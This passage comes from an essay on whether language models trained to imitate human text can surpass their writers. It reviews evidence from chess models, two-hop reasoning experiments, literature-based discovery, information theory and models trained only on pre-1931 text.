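A third possibility is that small networks reading bare move records can't play much better than 1500. *CHSM8* (2026) provides some evidence against this. It describes a new chess model, rated 1837, that also learned only by predicting moves. In matches, it was 363 points stronger than Zhang and colleagues' 1500 model and 166 points stronger than Chess-GPT, an earlier model with almost the same number of parameters as the 1500 model and the same kind of input. Chess-GPT therefore seems to be about 200 points stronger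 than the 1500 model, so neither size nor input format can explain a limit of 1500.

The same study shows that an imitator can fall far short of excellent players. The researchers trained 14 more versions of the model, each on one player's moves, and ten of those players are among today's best. Thirteen of the versions got better at predicting their player's moves, but playing strength stayed within 40 points of where it had started, far below that of any top professional.

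The best-writer ceiling is therefore false as a general rule, but the chess evidence against it comes from weak players. Imitation may work better on text than on game records, because people often write out the reasoning behind an answer, while game records contain only moves. Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, said in a March 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that models were bad at many-step reasoning in their heads but quite good at it when they could think out loud. A language model can imitate written planning one step at a time, which a chess model trained only on moves can't do.

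### Is predicting a writer harder than being one?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, made the other argument against the ceiling in 2023. He argued that pretraining rewards prediction, which can be much harder than producing text of the same kind. Anything a writer puts down counts as human text, but the network has to give a high probability to the particular words the writer chose. This challenges the intuition behind the ceiling, that copying a person takes no more ability than that person has.

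Suppose a web page lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by its factors. The writer can pick 53 and 61, multiply them and type 3233. A model reading from left to right sees 3233 first and has to factor it to predict what follows. If the page listed the factors first, the model would only have to multiply. A computer can instantly multiply two primes that are hundreds of digits long, but no publicly known method can feasibly factor the product on existing machines.

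Yudkowsky's more ordinary examples include news stories and the results sections of scientific papers. A scientist can run an experiment and write down what happened, but a model predicting the numbers from the description of the method would need to know how that part of the world works, perhaps better than the scientist did. A commenter on *Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities?* points out that people who could make such predictions wouldn't have needed the experiment.

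That essay makes the point with chess. If somebody posts games between two copies of Stockfish, the text has a human author, but predicting the moves well takes more chess skill than any human has. The essay suggests treating the internet as the work of the whole universe, with people as the part that types. It concedes that a network may be unable to learn chess at that level, and claims only that human authorship doesn't prove that it can't.

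Mistakes are another example, since making one takes no special ability, but predicting which one a person will make requires knowing that person very well. Yudkowsky compares the predictor to an actress playing a character who makes mistakes. She can reproduce them correctly without being as prone to them as the character is. A writer may also spend days on a passage that the network must predict with a fixed amount of computation per token.

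In a conversation reported in NVIDIA's *AI Opener* (2023), Sutskever said that a network has to learn "some representation of the process that produced the text". When Patel suggested that next-token prediction might only match human performance, Sutskever disagreed. He argued that to predict people well, a network must learn how their thoughts, feelings and ideas lead to what they do. If asked, it could then extrapolate from ordinary people to what a person of great insight would do, even if no such person exists. He thought this would work to a decent degree, but with limits.

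Sutskever's proposal depends on the network generalising beyond the text in a helpful direction, and accurate prediction alone doesn't guarantee that. When a story in the training text introduces a genius, an ordinary author wrote what the genius says. Most people who announce a proof of a famous unsolved problem are wrong. In both cases, the most accurate continuation is a human imitation of brilliance. A network that wrote something brilliant instead would be making a prediction error, unless the context made a brilliant author likely.

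By 2025 Sutskever was more doubtful about how well models generalise. When Patel interviewed him again, in *Ilya Sutskever*, he still described pretraining data as the world that people project onto text. But he said that models generalise "dramatically worse than people", and that a teenager who has seen a tiny fraction of the data knows much less but understands what they know more deeply.

### What the difficulty of the task can prove

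Jan Kulveit, an AI alignment researcher, replied that Yudkowsky had reached a correct conclusion by a faulty argument. Yudkowsky had written that the training task is harder than being a human. Kulveit objected that human brains also learn partly by predicting what their senses will report, and that this task has no upper limit either. A physicist who analyses collisions in a particle accelerator must predict the output of an enormously complicated process. Perfectly predicting what reaches a person's eyes would require as much understanding of the universe as perfectly predicting the internet.

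Kulveit thinks the two tasks can be compared meaningfully only at a stated level of performance. People can't predict web text as well as GPT-4 does, and GPT-4 couldn't predict the signals from a retina well enough to live as a person. Neither fact makes either one superior overall, just as being able to store a 50,000-digit number doesn't make a phone smarter than its owner.

Kulveit also questioned the argument about mistakes. The easiest way to predict a systematic mistake is often to reproduce the faulty reasoning behind it, which takes no more ability than the person has. Random mistakes are close to unpredictable, so devoting a network's limited resources to them would improve its predictions very little. Training could produce a network that understands a person's errors better than the person does, but it may well produce one that reasons more like the person.

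Yudkowsky answered that the post was meant only to refute people who say that imitating human text can't make a model smarter than the text. It didn't claim that every task humans face is easier. Kulveit agreed that those people are wrong, but still thought the difficulty of the task was a poor reason to think so. Kulveit thought it was better to compare the data that people and models receive, how each processes it, and the resources each has.

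I think there is a further gap between the best possible score on a task and the score that training reaches.

Kulveit gives the example of people who try to predict winning lottery numbers, where the difficulty of the task is no measure of how clever they are. Training reduces the average penalty across the corpus, and very hard tokens are rare. Suppose that learning to factor large numbers would reduce the penalty by 20 on one token in ten million. The average penalty would fall by 0.000002. Making the correct token 1% more probable everywhere would lower the average by about 0.01, roughly 5,000 times as much. Training also proceeds by small improvements, and a half-learned factoring method may not reduce the penalty at all.

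The prediction argument therefore removes one reason to believe in a ceiling, since nothing about predicting human text makes human ability a natural stopping point. It doesn't show how far any particular network will get.

### People against models at next-token prediction

Language models surpassed people some years ago at predicting the next token, the task they are trained on. In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) had 60 people each work through a random piece of web text, guessing each token before seeing it. The participants were right 29% of the time on average, while GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, was right 56% of the time. The smallest model in the comparison, with 125 million parameters, beat every participant.

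Practice made little difference. Seven people made more than 500 guesses each, which took roughly five hours, and their accuracy ranged from 26% to 32%. The players may have done worse because they were unfamiliar with tokens, which can be odd fragments of words. When the researchers counted only tokens that were whole words, the gap shrank considerably.

This game doesn't test the probabilities that models assign, and nobody could write out a probability for every entry in a vocabulary of 50,000. So in a second game, 54 people saw two candidates, one from the original text and one from a small model, and stated how likely each was to be the original. The researchers used the answers to estimate people's perplexity, which is the number of equally likely options that would give the same average penalty. People again did worse than small models. This estimate is rougher because the game offered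 only eleven probabilities and some players found the scoring confusing.

GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, predicted text better than people did but wrote less coherently. Shlegeris and colleagues explain that a writer needs only one reasonable continuation, while a predictor has to weigh all the plausible ones. Much of what helps with prediction, such as knowing how often an author uses a certain phrase or which rare names appear in the news, has little to do with writing well.

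High average accuracy can also hide errors on the tokens that matter most. Suppose the solution to an arithmetic problem is 40 tokens long and only the last token, the answer, requires calculation. A model that predicts every token correctly except the last is 97.5% accurate but gets the problem wrong. A person who writes clumsily but calculates correctly would be much less accurate at predicting the tokens but would score higher on an arithmetic exam.

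### Skill in predicting and skill in the output

A network may learn more than its writers know without showing it in its output. Suppose weak chess players fall for a certain trap 60% of the time, always by making the same tempting move. They avoid obvious traps more often than subtle ones, so a network that can recognise the trap and judge how subtle it is will predict their moves better. But at a temperature of 1, the same network makes the tempting move 60% of the time, because it picks each move as often as it predicts the players would. At a low temperature, it makes that move nearly every time, because that move is the most likely one.

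Zhang and colleagues mapped the activity in the last hidden layer of one of their chess models, the final stage of processing before it chooses a move. Positions with similar chances of winning tended to lie close together. The model had learned something about who was ahead, although it was trained only to predict the text of the game. Weak players can often tell who is ahead too, so the map isn't evidence of hidden skill beyond theirs.

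If a network has such skill, a user may be able to draw it out with a prompt that makes the moves likely to come from a stronger player. Further training can go beyond that by changing the objective. A reward for winning would favour moves that avoid the trap, and the network could find them using the same ability to recognise the trap that had helped it predict who would fall in.

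## Can a model use everything its writers knew between them?

In the three-writer exam, a model that scores 9 reaches the pooled-knowledge ceiling, and one that scores 10 exceeds it. Imitating the right writer on each question is enough to score 9, but not 10, because all three writers get the tenth question wrong.

### Matching each question to the right writer

Abreu and colleagues prove a condition for outscoring two writers, a and b, by imitating them. Let r_x(f_a) be the mark that a can expect on question x, and let g(a|x) be the probability that a is the author when x comes up in the training text. A model that reproduces the mixture of writers can outscore both a and b only if

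E_x[(r_x(f_a) − r_x(f_b)) (g(a|x) − g(b|x))] > 0

where E_x is the average over the test questions. The first bracket is a's lead in skill on the question, and the second is a's lead in how often each of them writes about it. The product is positive when the better-informed writer also writes more. On the whole, then, people must write more often about what they know than about what they don't.

Suppose a lawyer and a chemist take an exam that is half law and half chemistry. Each scores 90% in their own subject and 30% in the other, so both average 60%. If the lawyer writes 80% of the law text and the chemist writes 80% of the chemistry text, the product is 0.36 on every question, and the model scores 78%. If each writes half of the text on both subjects, the product is zero and the model scores 60%, the same as its writers. If each writes 80% of the text on the other's subject, the model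 scores 42%.

The model differs from a only when it imitates b, so its lead over a is the average of g(b|x)(r_x(f_b) − r_x(f_a)). Its lead over b is the same expression with a and b swapped. If the model beats both writers, both leads are positive, and adding them gives the condition. But the sum can be positive when only one lead is, so the condition doesn't guarantee that the model beats both writers. For example, if a scores 90% on everything, b scores 50%, and a writes 80% of the text, the leads add up to 0.24, but the model scores 82%, less than a.

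Beating both writers is also easier than reaching the ceiling set by their pooled knowledge. In the first version of the lawyer's exam, that ceiling is 90%, and the model falls 12 points short because it still imitates the less-informed writer a fifth of the time. Lowering the temperature can recover some of those points if the better-informed writer's answer is the most probable one.

To test the idea, the researchers built a fictional world with about 25,000 people, places and things, connected by 54,500 facts. They divided the facts into 5,000 clusters that could serve as areas of expertise. Each simulated expert knew 1% of the facts in some runs and 10% in others, and had false beliefs about the rest. The researchers then trained GPT-2 on a million paragraphs by these experts.

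A setting called α controlled how closely the experts kept to their own fields. An expert whose accuracy on a cluster was s wrote down each fact about it with probability αs + (1 − α). At α = 1, experts wrote nothing about clusters they knew nothing about. At α = 0.8, the lowest value tested, they wrote down a fifth of their false beliefs about such clusters. With enough experts, the model answered almost every question correctly, even when each expert knew only 1% of the facts. Its accuracy rose with α.

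The pooled-knowledge ceiling depends on the number of experts. If each expert knows 1% of the facts, it takes at least 100 experts to know everything between them, and even 100 would leave about 37% of the facts unknown to anyone if their knowledge were scattered at random. How close the model comes to the ceiling then depends on α, and even a small drop below 1 can matter a great deal. Suppose one expert in 100 knows a cluster perfectly and the other 99 know nothing about it. At α = 1, everything written about the cluster is true. At α = 0.99 only about half of it is, and at α = 0.8 less than 5%. A model could still give the true answer at a low temperature if the 99 made different mistakes, so some of its success at lower values of α may have come from error removal.

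When the loudest writers are the least informed, as with astrology, the product is negative on those questions. But the condition is an average across questions, so a model can outscore every writer on a broad exam and still do worse than most of them on the astrology questions. A high total score is therefore no evidence that the model's answers reflect the best-informed writers on every subject.

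Text contains clues about who is reliable. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) describes earlier experiments in which models trained on text that agreed with reliable sources and contradicted unreliable ones then absorbed more from the reliable sources. This might help a model answer a new question about the planets, but if it is given a horoscope to continue, the most likely continuation is still more astrology.

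### Two observers and a question neither can answer

Cunningham shows with a small example how two people's records can contain an answer that neither of them has. Picture a machine with three switches and a dial. Each switch counts as 1 when it is up and −1 when it is down, and the dial shows

5 × (first switch) + 2 × (second switch) + 1 × (third switch)

The weights are 5, 2 and 1, but nobody knows them at first. Observer A sees the dial read 8 with all the switches up, and 4 with only the second one down. Moving a switch from up to down changes the reading by twice its weight, so the drop of 4 tells A that the second weight is 2. Observer B also sees the 8, then a 6 with only the third switch down, and learns that the third weight is 1.

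A and B are asked what the dial will show with the first switch up and the other two down, written (1, −1, −1). A knows that the first and third weights add up to 6, but not what each one is. In Cunningham's model, people with no reason to favour one weight over another split the total evenly, so A believes the weights are 3, 2 and 3 and predicts −2. B believes they are 3.5, 3.5 and 1 and predicts −1. A learner with both sets of records can work out all three weights and correctly predict 5 − 2 − 1 = 2.

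| Switches | True reading | A's answer | B's answer | Learner trained on what they saw | Learner trained on all their guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| (1, −1, 1) | 4 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 2.5 |
| (1, 1, −1) | 6 | 2 | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| (1, −1, −1) | 2 | −2 | −1 | 2 | −1.5 |

In the last row, the learner passes the pooled-knowledge ceiling. Averaging can't explain this, because both observers guess too low and the mean of their guesses, −1.5, is worse than B's answer alone. The learner succeeds by combining the observations behind the guesses.

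The last column covers people writing outside their expertise. Suppose A and B each write an answer for every setting of the switches, whether or not they have seen it. Cunningham conjectures that the learner would then end up with the average of their beliefs, which here gives weights of 3.25, 2.75 and 2. A learner with those weights gets the new question wrong, as well as two questions that one of the observers had answered correctly. The extra text makes the learner worse, even though the original observations are still in the data.

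The inference is easy in the example because the learner knows from the start that the answer is a weighted sum, but a language model has to discover what kind of rule connects its facts. In 2023, Cunningham had not found a clear example of a question that a language model could answer accurately and no human could. The best candidates involved languages, where a model can combine abilities that come from different writers. GPT-3 answered questions fairly well in Catalan, which made up only 0.02% of its training text, so it could presumably tell a Catalan speaker things that no Catalan speaker knew. A model might also translate between two languages when no living person speaks both.

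### Joining facts from different experts

Abreu and colleagues tested this kind of combination with two-hop questions, which require two facts in sequence. One question from their fictional world is which award the screenwriter of *Glyndor Aetheralis* received. The model has to find the screenwriter, then the award. The screenwriter is the bridge, which means the answer to the first step and the subject of the second.

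Each expert knew a single cluster and wrote only true statements. The researchers trained a one-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 on six million paragraphs of single facts, plus 80,000 two-hop statements to teach it the format. Each two-hop statement joined two facts from the same expert's cluster. The test questions joined facts from two different clusters, so any one expert could only have guessed the answers.

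The model could recall nearly all the single facts but answered only 34% of the test questions correctly. Guessing the most common answer of the right type, such as the most frequent award, would have scored 20%. Accuracy rose steadily as the researchers added two-hop examples, but they ran out of examples that a single expert could supply. Rewording the single-fact paragraphs in several ways raised the score to 37%, while rewording the two-hop statements made no difference.

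When the model wrote down the bridge before its answer, it got more than 60% right. Once it has written the screenwriter's name, it only needs to say which award that person received, and one of the experts knows that. According to the paper, this reduces combination to selection. The result still passes the pooled-knowledge ceiling, because no expert could have answered the original question, but the model achieves it by imitating one expert and then another.

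The researchers also give a theoretical reason to expect a model to combine facts without writing out the steps. A network could memorise every two-hop answer, or it could store the single facts and learn one general procedure for joining them. A town might have ten facts leading to it, such as the people born there, and ten leading from it, such as its mayor and its river. Those twenty facts produce 100 two-hop questions. With enough examples, storing the facts and the procedure takes less room than storing all the answers. A learner biased towards the simplest solution should then learn the procedure, which also works across fields.

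Their experiment casts some doubt on this. The 80,000 two-hop examples outnumbered the 54,500 single facts, so the procedure should have been the simpler solution unless it was very hard to learn. Yet the model scored only 14 points above guessing. Real networks evidently don't always learn the simplest solution, even when the training data favour it.

Abreu and colleagues mention "skill discovery" but don't define or cover it. The term presumably means acquiring an ability that the writers' combined knowledge doesn't contain. Every answer in their tests followed from facts the experts had written down, so the experiments can't show whether imitation could lead to an answer that doesn't follow from such facts.

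### Why separate documents are a problem

Combining facts from training without writing out the steps is a form of out-of-context reasoning. *Out-of-Context Reasoning in LLMs* (Evans, 2026) defines this as reaching a conclusion through reasoning that appears nowhere in the text the model is currently reading. Whether a model can combine facts this way depends heavily on how it learned them.

In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) trained four models, including GPT-4o, on invented facts, such as that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. The models learned the individual facts perfectly. But when they had to name the city where Russ's spouse was born without writing out the steps, they did no better than chance, even though they had trained on hundreds of similar questions about other couples. They did well when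 they could write out the steps.

In tests, Llama 3 8B could combine two facts without writing out the steps at a rate above chance when both facts appeared in the same training document. It could also do so when one of the facts came from pretraining. For instance, after learning that an invented person's favourite programming language was Scala, the model could sometimes name Scala's creator. It answered about 20% of such questions correctly. It knew the fact from pretraining only about 65% of the time, so it made the connection in roughly a third of the cases where it could have.

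A likely cause is that a network uses a fact differently when reporting it than when building on it. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, examined a small network with eight layers, the successive stages of its calculation. By the fifth layer it had usually identified the bridge. The later layers then had to look up a second fact about the bridge, but training on single facts had prepared them only to turn a finished answer into a word. The network could combine two facts only if the second had already appeared in some other combination during training. Running the signal through the same layers twice largely fixed this, because the layers that look up facts were used again. Writing the bridge down has a similar effect, because the network reads it back as an ordinary word.

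Models trained on English sentences show the same dependence on earlier combinations. Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, trained small models on biographies of 100,000 invented people. The models answered up to 97% of single-fact questions correctly but almost no two-hop questions, such as when somebody's closest friend was born. Adding combined facts about some of the people to the training data raised two-hop accuracy to as much as 76% on new questions about that group. For everyone else it stayed at 1% or 2%, whatever the format. The models had apparently learned more about particular people but had not learned a general way to combine facts.

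Changing the architecture may not be enough. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, note that most of these controlled experiments train the network to predict only the final answer, while real language models learn to predict every word. When trained to predict every word, a standard network and two looped designs answered almost no two-hop questions whose bridge had not appeared in two-hop questions during training. The paper's own looped design improved for a while and then got worse, even though it could still recall both facts.

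These are mostly small networks, and large models have improved quickly. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, from January 2026, tested models on real facts with questions like "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" Without written steps, GPT-4 answered 9.7% of two-hop questions correctly and Google's Gemini 3 Pro answered 60%. On three-hop questions, the scores were 3.9% and 34%. No model did clearly better than chance on four-hop questions. For Gemini 3 Pro's scores, the question was followed by a meaningless count from 1 to 300, which apparently gave the model more room to calculate. Without the count, it scored 46% on two-hop questions.

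Many people know both that Tesla died at 86 and that element 86 is radon, so a correct answer doesn't exceed the pooled-knowledge ceiling. But the models probably hadn't memorised the answers, because the questions pair facts that rarely appear together. The near-total failures with invented facts therefore look more like a weakness of small networks and short training than a general limit on imitation.

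Models can also draw one conclusion from thousands of separate documents. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) trained GPT-3.5 on statements of the distance or direction between known cities and a place called only "City 50337". The known cities were all at least 2,000 kilometres away, and the distances contained deliberate errors. No document named the place, but the model could afterwards identify it as Paris and answer questions about its food, without writing out any reasoning. This resembles the machine with three switches, except that the model also had to use geography it already knew. The ability was unreliable in these experiments, especially in smaller models and with more complicated patterns.

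Developers can make the task easier by bringing related facts together before training. *WRAP++* (2026) describes a program that follows links between Wikipedia pages and writes questions and answers that draw on two linked pages. The program produced 80 billion tokens of this text. But a link between two pages usually means an editor has already noticed that they are related.

### Facts that nobody has put together

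In 1986 Don Swanson, an information scientist, found a possible treatment for Raynaud's disease by reading articles that no one had connected. The disease restricts blood flow to the fingers and toes, usually in the cold. As *EpiphaNet* recounts, Swanson found a few reports that patients' blood was unusually thick and their red blood cells unusually stiff. He then searched for articles that discussed these properties of blood without mentioning Raynaud's, and some reported that fish oil in the diet made blood thinner and red cells more flexible. Together, the two sets of articles suggested that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's, but neither suggested it alone.

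Swanson called such connections "undiscovered public knowledge". According to *Conceptual biology, hypothesis discovery, and text mining*, they arise when researchers in two fields don't know about each other's work. Neither the Raynaud's specialists nor the fish oil researchers could have proposed the treatment from their own literature, though the two literatures together contained everything needed to propose it. Swanson later found a similar link between magnesium and migraine.

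The steps have the same structure as a two-hop question, with blood thickness as the bridge. But a two-hop question specifies where to start and which relation to follow. Someone who asks whether fish oil might help with Raynaud's has already done most of Swanson's work. Noticing that the question is worth asking is harder, and a model that combines facts only when prompted could store the facts from both literatures for years without suggesting the link. This is relevant to Dwarkesh Patel's question about why models with so much knowledge had made so few discoveries.

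Even a systematic search can rank a good connection far down its list. *Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships* describes a program that listed subjects with an implied link to Raynaud's and ranked them by how many intermediate concepts they shared with it. Fish oil ranked 1,025th. Magnesium ranked 166th on the list for migraine, and a more sophisticated method ranked both even lower.

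Many of the links on such a list will be false. If Hay is Russ's spouse and was born in Showing, then Russ's spouse must have been born in Showing. But if a disease thickens the blood and fish oil thins it, fish oil may still do nothing for the disease, because thick blood might be a symptom and not the cause. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization or Hallucination?*, argue that language models draw correct inferences from newly learned facts and invent false ones through the same mechanism, the association of concepts. A model that joins facts more freely may therefore propose more treatments like Swanson's and more that don't work, and the articles it learned from may not contain enough evidence to tell them apart.

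## How much can be inferred from text at all?

The text-inference ceiling is the most that a reader with perfect reasoning and unlimited time could infer from the text. If nobody had given fish oil to people with Raynaud's disease and written down the result, even this reader could only estimate from the medical literature the odds that it helps. This ceiling is usually far higher than the other three, but no improvement in training or sampling can get a model past it.

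### What no reader can recover

The limit comes from a theorem called the data-processing inequality. Let W be some fact about the world, X the text, and Y anything a computer makes from the text, such as a trained model or its answers. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, state the theorem as

I(Y; W) ≤ I(X; W)

where I is mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Processing a text can lose information about the world but can't add any. Random choices made during training don't help, because they have nothing to do with W.

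If a medieval king tossed a fair coin in private and never mentioned the result, and nothing later depended on it, human text carries zero bits about the result, and any model's answer has a 50% chance of being right. Text also carries no information about the value of a physical constant that nobody has measured and that no known theory connects to anything measured.

Imprecise measurements are a less extreme case. If 100 laboratories publish values for a constant, each with an independent error of about 1%, the average of their values has an error of about 0.1%. A reader who averages them knows the constant ten times as precisely as any of the laboratories, well past the best-writer ceiling. But studying the same 100 papers for longer won't reduce the error to 0.01%. That would take 10,000 such measurements or a better instrument.

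The inequality applies only to what a computer derives from the text alone. A model that also receives a photograph or the result of a new experiment can learn things the text lacked. The AI researcher Yann LeCun was addressing a separate question, how much the text leaves out, when he compared text with sensory data.

### What the inequality leaves open

A set of axioms determines which theorems follow from it. A perfect reader of the axioms has no uncertainty about those theorems, so the inequality doesn't prevent a model from proving one that no writer suspected.

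A model could also find patterns that nobody noticed in published data. Tycho Brahe's records of the position of Mars contained the evidence for an elliptical orbit before Johannes Kepler worked it out, and Kepler needed no further observations to do so.

This makes the ceiling very high, but also a poor guide to what a real model will do. A perfect reader would find a theorem that took centuries to prove as easy as 2 + 2 = 4, and the inequality can't distinguish between the two because it ignores how much work an inference requires.

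### Information for a reader with limited time

Finzi and colleagues argue that the classical measures of information misdescribe learning because they assume unlimited computation. One of their examples is AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself. The rules of chess and the learning procedure fit into a short program, so by the classical measures the trained network contains almost no more information than that program. Yet AlphaZero plays better than any human, and its network stores megabytes of learned information about openings, tactics and the value of pieces.

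Their alternative starts from a way of sending data. To send somebody a dataset X, you could first send a program P that predicts it, then whatever corrections are needed to turn the predictions into the actual data. The program must run within a time limit T. The best program is the one that makes the whole message shortest:

P* = the P that minimises |P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

Here |P| is the length of the program in bits, and the second term is the expected length of the corrections. Finzi and colleagues call the length of P* the epiplexity of the data, which measures how much structure a reader with that much time can extract. They call the expected length of the corrections the time-bounded entropy, which measures how much looks random to that reader.

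A million tosses of a fair coin have a million bits of time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity, because the best program just predicts 50% every time. A million alternating zeros and ones have hardly any of either. A good pseudorandom generator stretches a short secret number into a long string of digits, and how much information the string contains depends on how much computing time the reader has. To a reader with unlimited time, it contains no more information than the secret number. Finzi and colleagues prove that to a reader with a realistic time limit, the string looks almost entirely random and has almost no structure to learn.

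They also ran experiments with cellular automata, in which a row of cells, each on or off, changes step by step according to a fixed rule. Each cell's next state depends only on itself and its two neighbours. They trained language models to predict a row of 64 cells after 48 steps, given the starting row. The models mastered rule 15 quickly, made no progress on rule 30, and kept improving slowly on rule 54 as they received more computation. The three rules are equally short, and the starting row completely determines the final row, so by the classical measures the final row adds no information under any of them. Yet only rule 54 gave the models a lot to learn.

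Finzi and colleagues use an experiment to answer the imitation-ceiling argument that models trained on human data can't surpass human intelligence, because training can at best match the process that produced the data. In the experiment, a program generated sequences from a table giving the chances that each of eight symbols would follow another. The models saw the sequence and the table with part of it missing. The program only had to look up the chances, but the models also had to estimate the missing ones from the symbols so far. They learned to do both, although the program contained no method of estimation. The experiment is a measurable example of Yudkowsky's point that prediction is harder than writing.

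The result shows that a model can acquire a method that its source never used. It doesn't show that a model can exceed the text-inference ceiling, since a perfect reader would make the same estimates. In a harder version using rule 30, the computation needed grew exponentially with the number of hidden cells, so a model with a fixed amount of compute would soon be unable to make those estimates. Finzi and colleagues also caution that epiplexity measures how much structure a model learns, whether or not that structure is useful for a particular task.

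### Why the remaining loss isn't a limit on skill

Language models' prediction loss falls in a fairly regular way as they grow and train on more text. Finzi and colleagues use a standard formula for this:

L(N, D) = E + (N/N₀)^(−α) + (D/D₀)^(−β)

N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers in the network, and D is the number of training tokens. The other symbols are constants fitted to the data. As N and D grow, the last two terms shrink towards zero, but E remains. A reader might take E for the point where models run out of things to learn from people, and so for a kind of ceiling on ability.

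But E mostly reflects choices that nobody could predict, such as whether a writer puts "so" or "therefore". *Connecting the Dots* includes an experiment with biased coins that helps distinguish this unpredictability from a model's errors. Suppose a coin lands heads 70% of the time. A model that gives heads a probability of exactly 70% still has an average loss of 0.88 bits per toss, and no model could do better, because individual tosses are random. A model that gives heads a probability of 80% has an average loss of 0.92 bits, and only the extra 0.04 bits come from its error about the coin.

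Models were trained on individual tosses, then asked about the coins. A learner needed at least 122 tosses to tell a 70% coin from an 80% coin with 90% confidence. The models weren't very accurate when asked for the bias directly, but the probabilities they gave identified the coin a model had trained on in 22 of 24 cases for GPT-3.5 and all eight for GPT-4. A single toss can't establish the bias, so the models must have combined many of them.

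A model with a higher loss can even be more skilled. Finzi and colleagues trained models on chess games with the final position written either after the moves or before them. Predicting the moves from the final position is harder than working out the final position from the moves. Models trained on games that put the final position first had a higher loss, but after further training they were significantly better than the others at judging which side was ahead, and about as good at chess puzzles. The harder task seems to have made them learn more about the board.

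E limits how well anyone can guess the next word. A model's loss can approach E while the model gets much better at mathematics, or remain well above E while the model knows more than its writers.

### A hidden city and a missing law of gravity

*Connecting the Dots* tested GPT-3.5 on five hidden cities, including "City 50337", which the model identified as Paris. The researchers trained ten copies of the model, using about 5,000 documents for each city. When asked directly, the models named the right city 56% of the time. When asked to choose a typical food from a list that included foods from neighbouring countries, they gave the right one an average probability of 57%.

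Another test used 19 simple arithmetic functions, such as adding 14 or dividing by 3 and rounding down. Each was named with a random string of letters, and the training documents gave only inputs and outputs. After training, the models could write correct definitions of most of the simpler functions and could often work backwards from an output to an input. They struggled with functions that combined multiplication and addition.

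GPT-3.5 did worse when it saw up to 200 of the documents in its prompt and had to answer without written reasoning. This suggests it had made the inferences during training, rather than recalling the documents and working out the answer when asked. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that the researchers gave to both.

These models had already learned where Paris is and what adding 14 means. They had to recognise which familiar place or function fitted the evidence, which is easier than forming a new concept. Vafa, Chang and colleagues set a harder test in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), using a network that started with no knowledge of physics.

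A network with 109 million parameters learned to predict the next position of simulated planets orbiting suns. It trained on ten million sequences of positions recorded at regular intervals, or 20 billion tokens. On solar systems it hadn't seen, its predictions had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 means perfect prediction. Newton's law of gravity generated every orbit, so a perfect reader who considered the possible laws could have found it.

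To test whether the network had found Newton's law, the researchers trained it further to predict the force on each planet, using 1% of the true forces in our solar system as examples. Its predictions for the rest were poor. They then trained it on force strengths from 10,000 solar systems and had a program search for a formula that matched its predictions. On five samples of solar systems, the program found five different formulas, all nonsensical. In one, the force depended on the cosine of the cosine of a mass but not on distance. When the researchers gave a simpler learner the true masses and positions, the same search recovered Newton's law every time.

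The test was arguably unfair in one way. A planet's mass has almost no effect on its path around a much heavier sun, but the force on the planet is proportional to its mass. The recorded orbits therefore contained very little information about part of what the network had to predict, and no amount of training could have supplied it, by the data-processing inequality. But this doesn't explain why none of the five formulas contained the inverse square of the distance, which can be inferred from the orbits.

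Vafa and colleagues found something similar in networks trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello. The networks usually predicted legal moves. When the researchers trained one to reconstruct the board, it often got the pieces wrong but produced a board with exactly the same legal moves as the real one. It had learned little beyond what it needed to predict the next move.

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced part of the gravity failure to how the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a separate token. Nothing in the tokens themselves showed that bin 3,000 was next to bin 3,001, so the network had to learn this in training. It never fully did, and without an accurate map it couldn't calculate the distances on which gravity depends.

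Liu and colleagues first gave the network coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise during training so that small errors wouldn't build up. These two changes were enough for it to learn ellipses, as Kepler had. The researchers then restricted how far back it could look. Under Newton's laws, a planet's current position and the one just before it are enough to determine the next. With a long history, the network fitted an ellipse through the past positions and continued the curve. It couldn't do that with a very short history, and it developed an internal representation of the forces instead.

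The orbits contained evidence for Newton's law, and whether a network found it depended on how the researchers had built the network. Their design changes were not specific to gravity. But Liu and colleagues knew which law they were looking for, and a scientist studying an unknown law wouldn't know in advance how much of the past to hide from the network.

### Models that know nothing after 1930

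Another way to test what text implies is to train a model only on old text and see whether it can reach later discoveries. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has asked whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. An ideal test would need a model trained this way that is as capable as today's best, and a collection of text with nothing from after the cutoff, but nobody has either yet.

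In a June 2026 comparison, the largest of these models is talkie, with 13 billion parameters. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, trained it on 260 billion tokens of English published before 1931. They suggest testing such models on inventions like the helicopter, which Igor Sikorsky patented in 1935, and on Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers. Their first results instead cover historical events and programming.

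In the programming test, models trained on old text saw some short programs in Python, a modern programming language, and then had to write new ones. With 100 attempts at each problem, they solved far fewer problems than equivalent models trained on the web, though larger models did better. Every correct program was either a single simple line or a small change to an example. One prompt included a program that encoded a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and talkie wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus sign. This is a sensible inference about a kind of machine that didn't exist in 1930, but the prompt supplied most of what the model needed.

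Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, built a similar model called TypewriterLM and compared several models on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions.

| Model | Latest text | Parameters | ARC-Easy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.29 billion | 36.7% |
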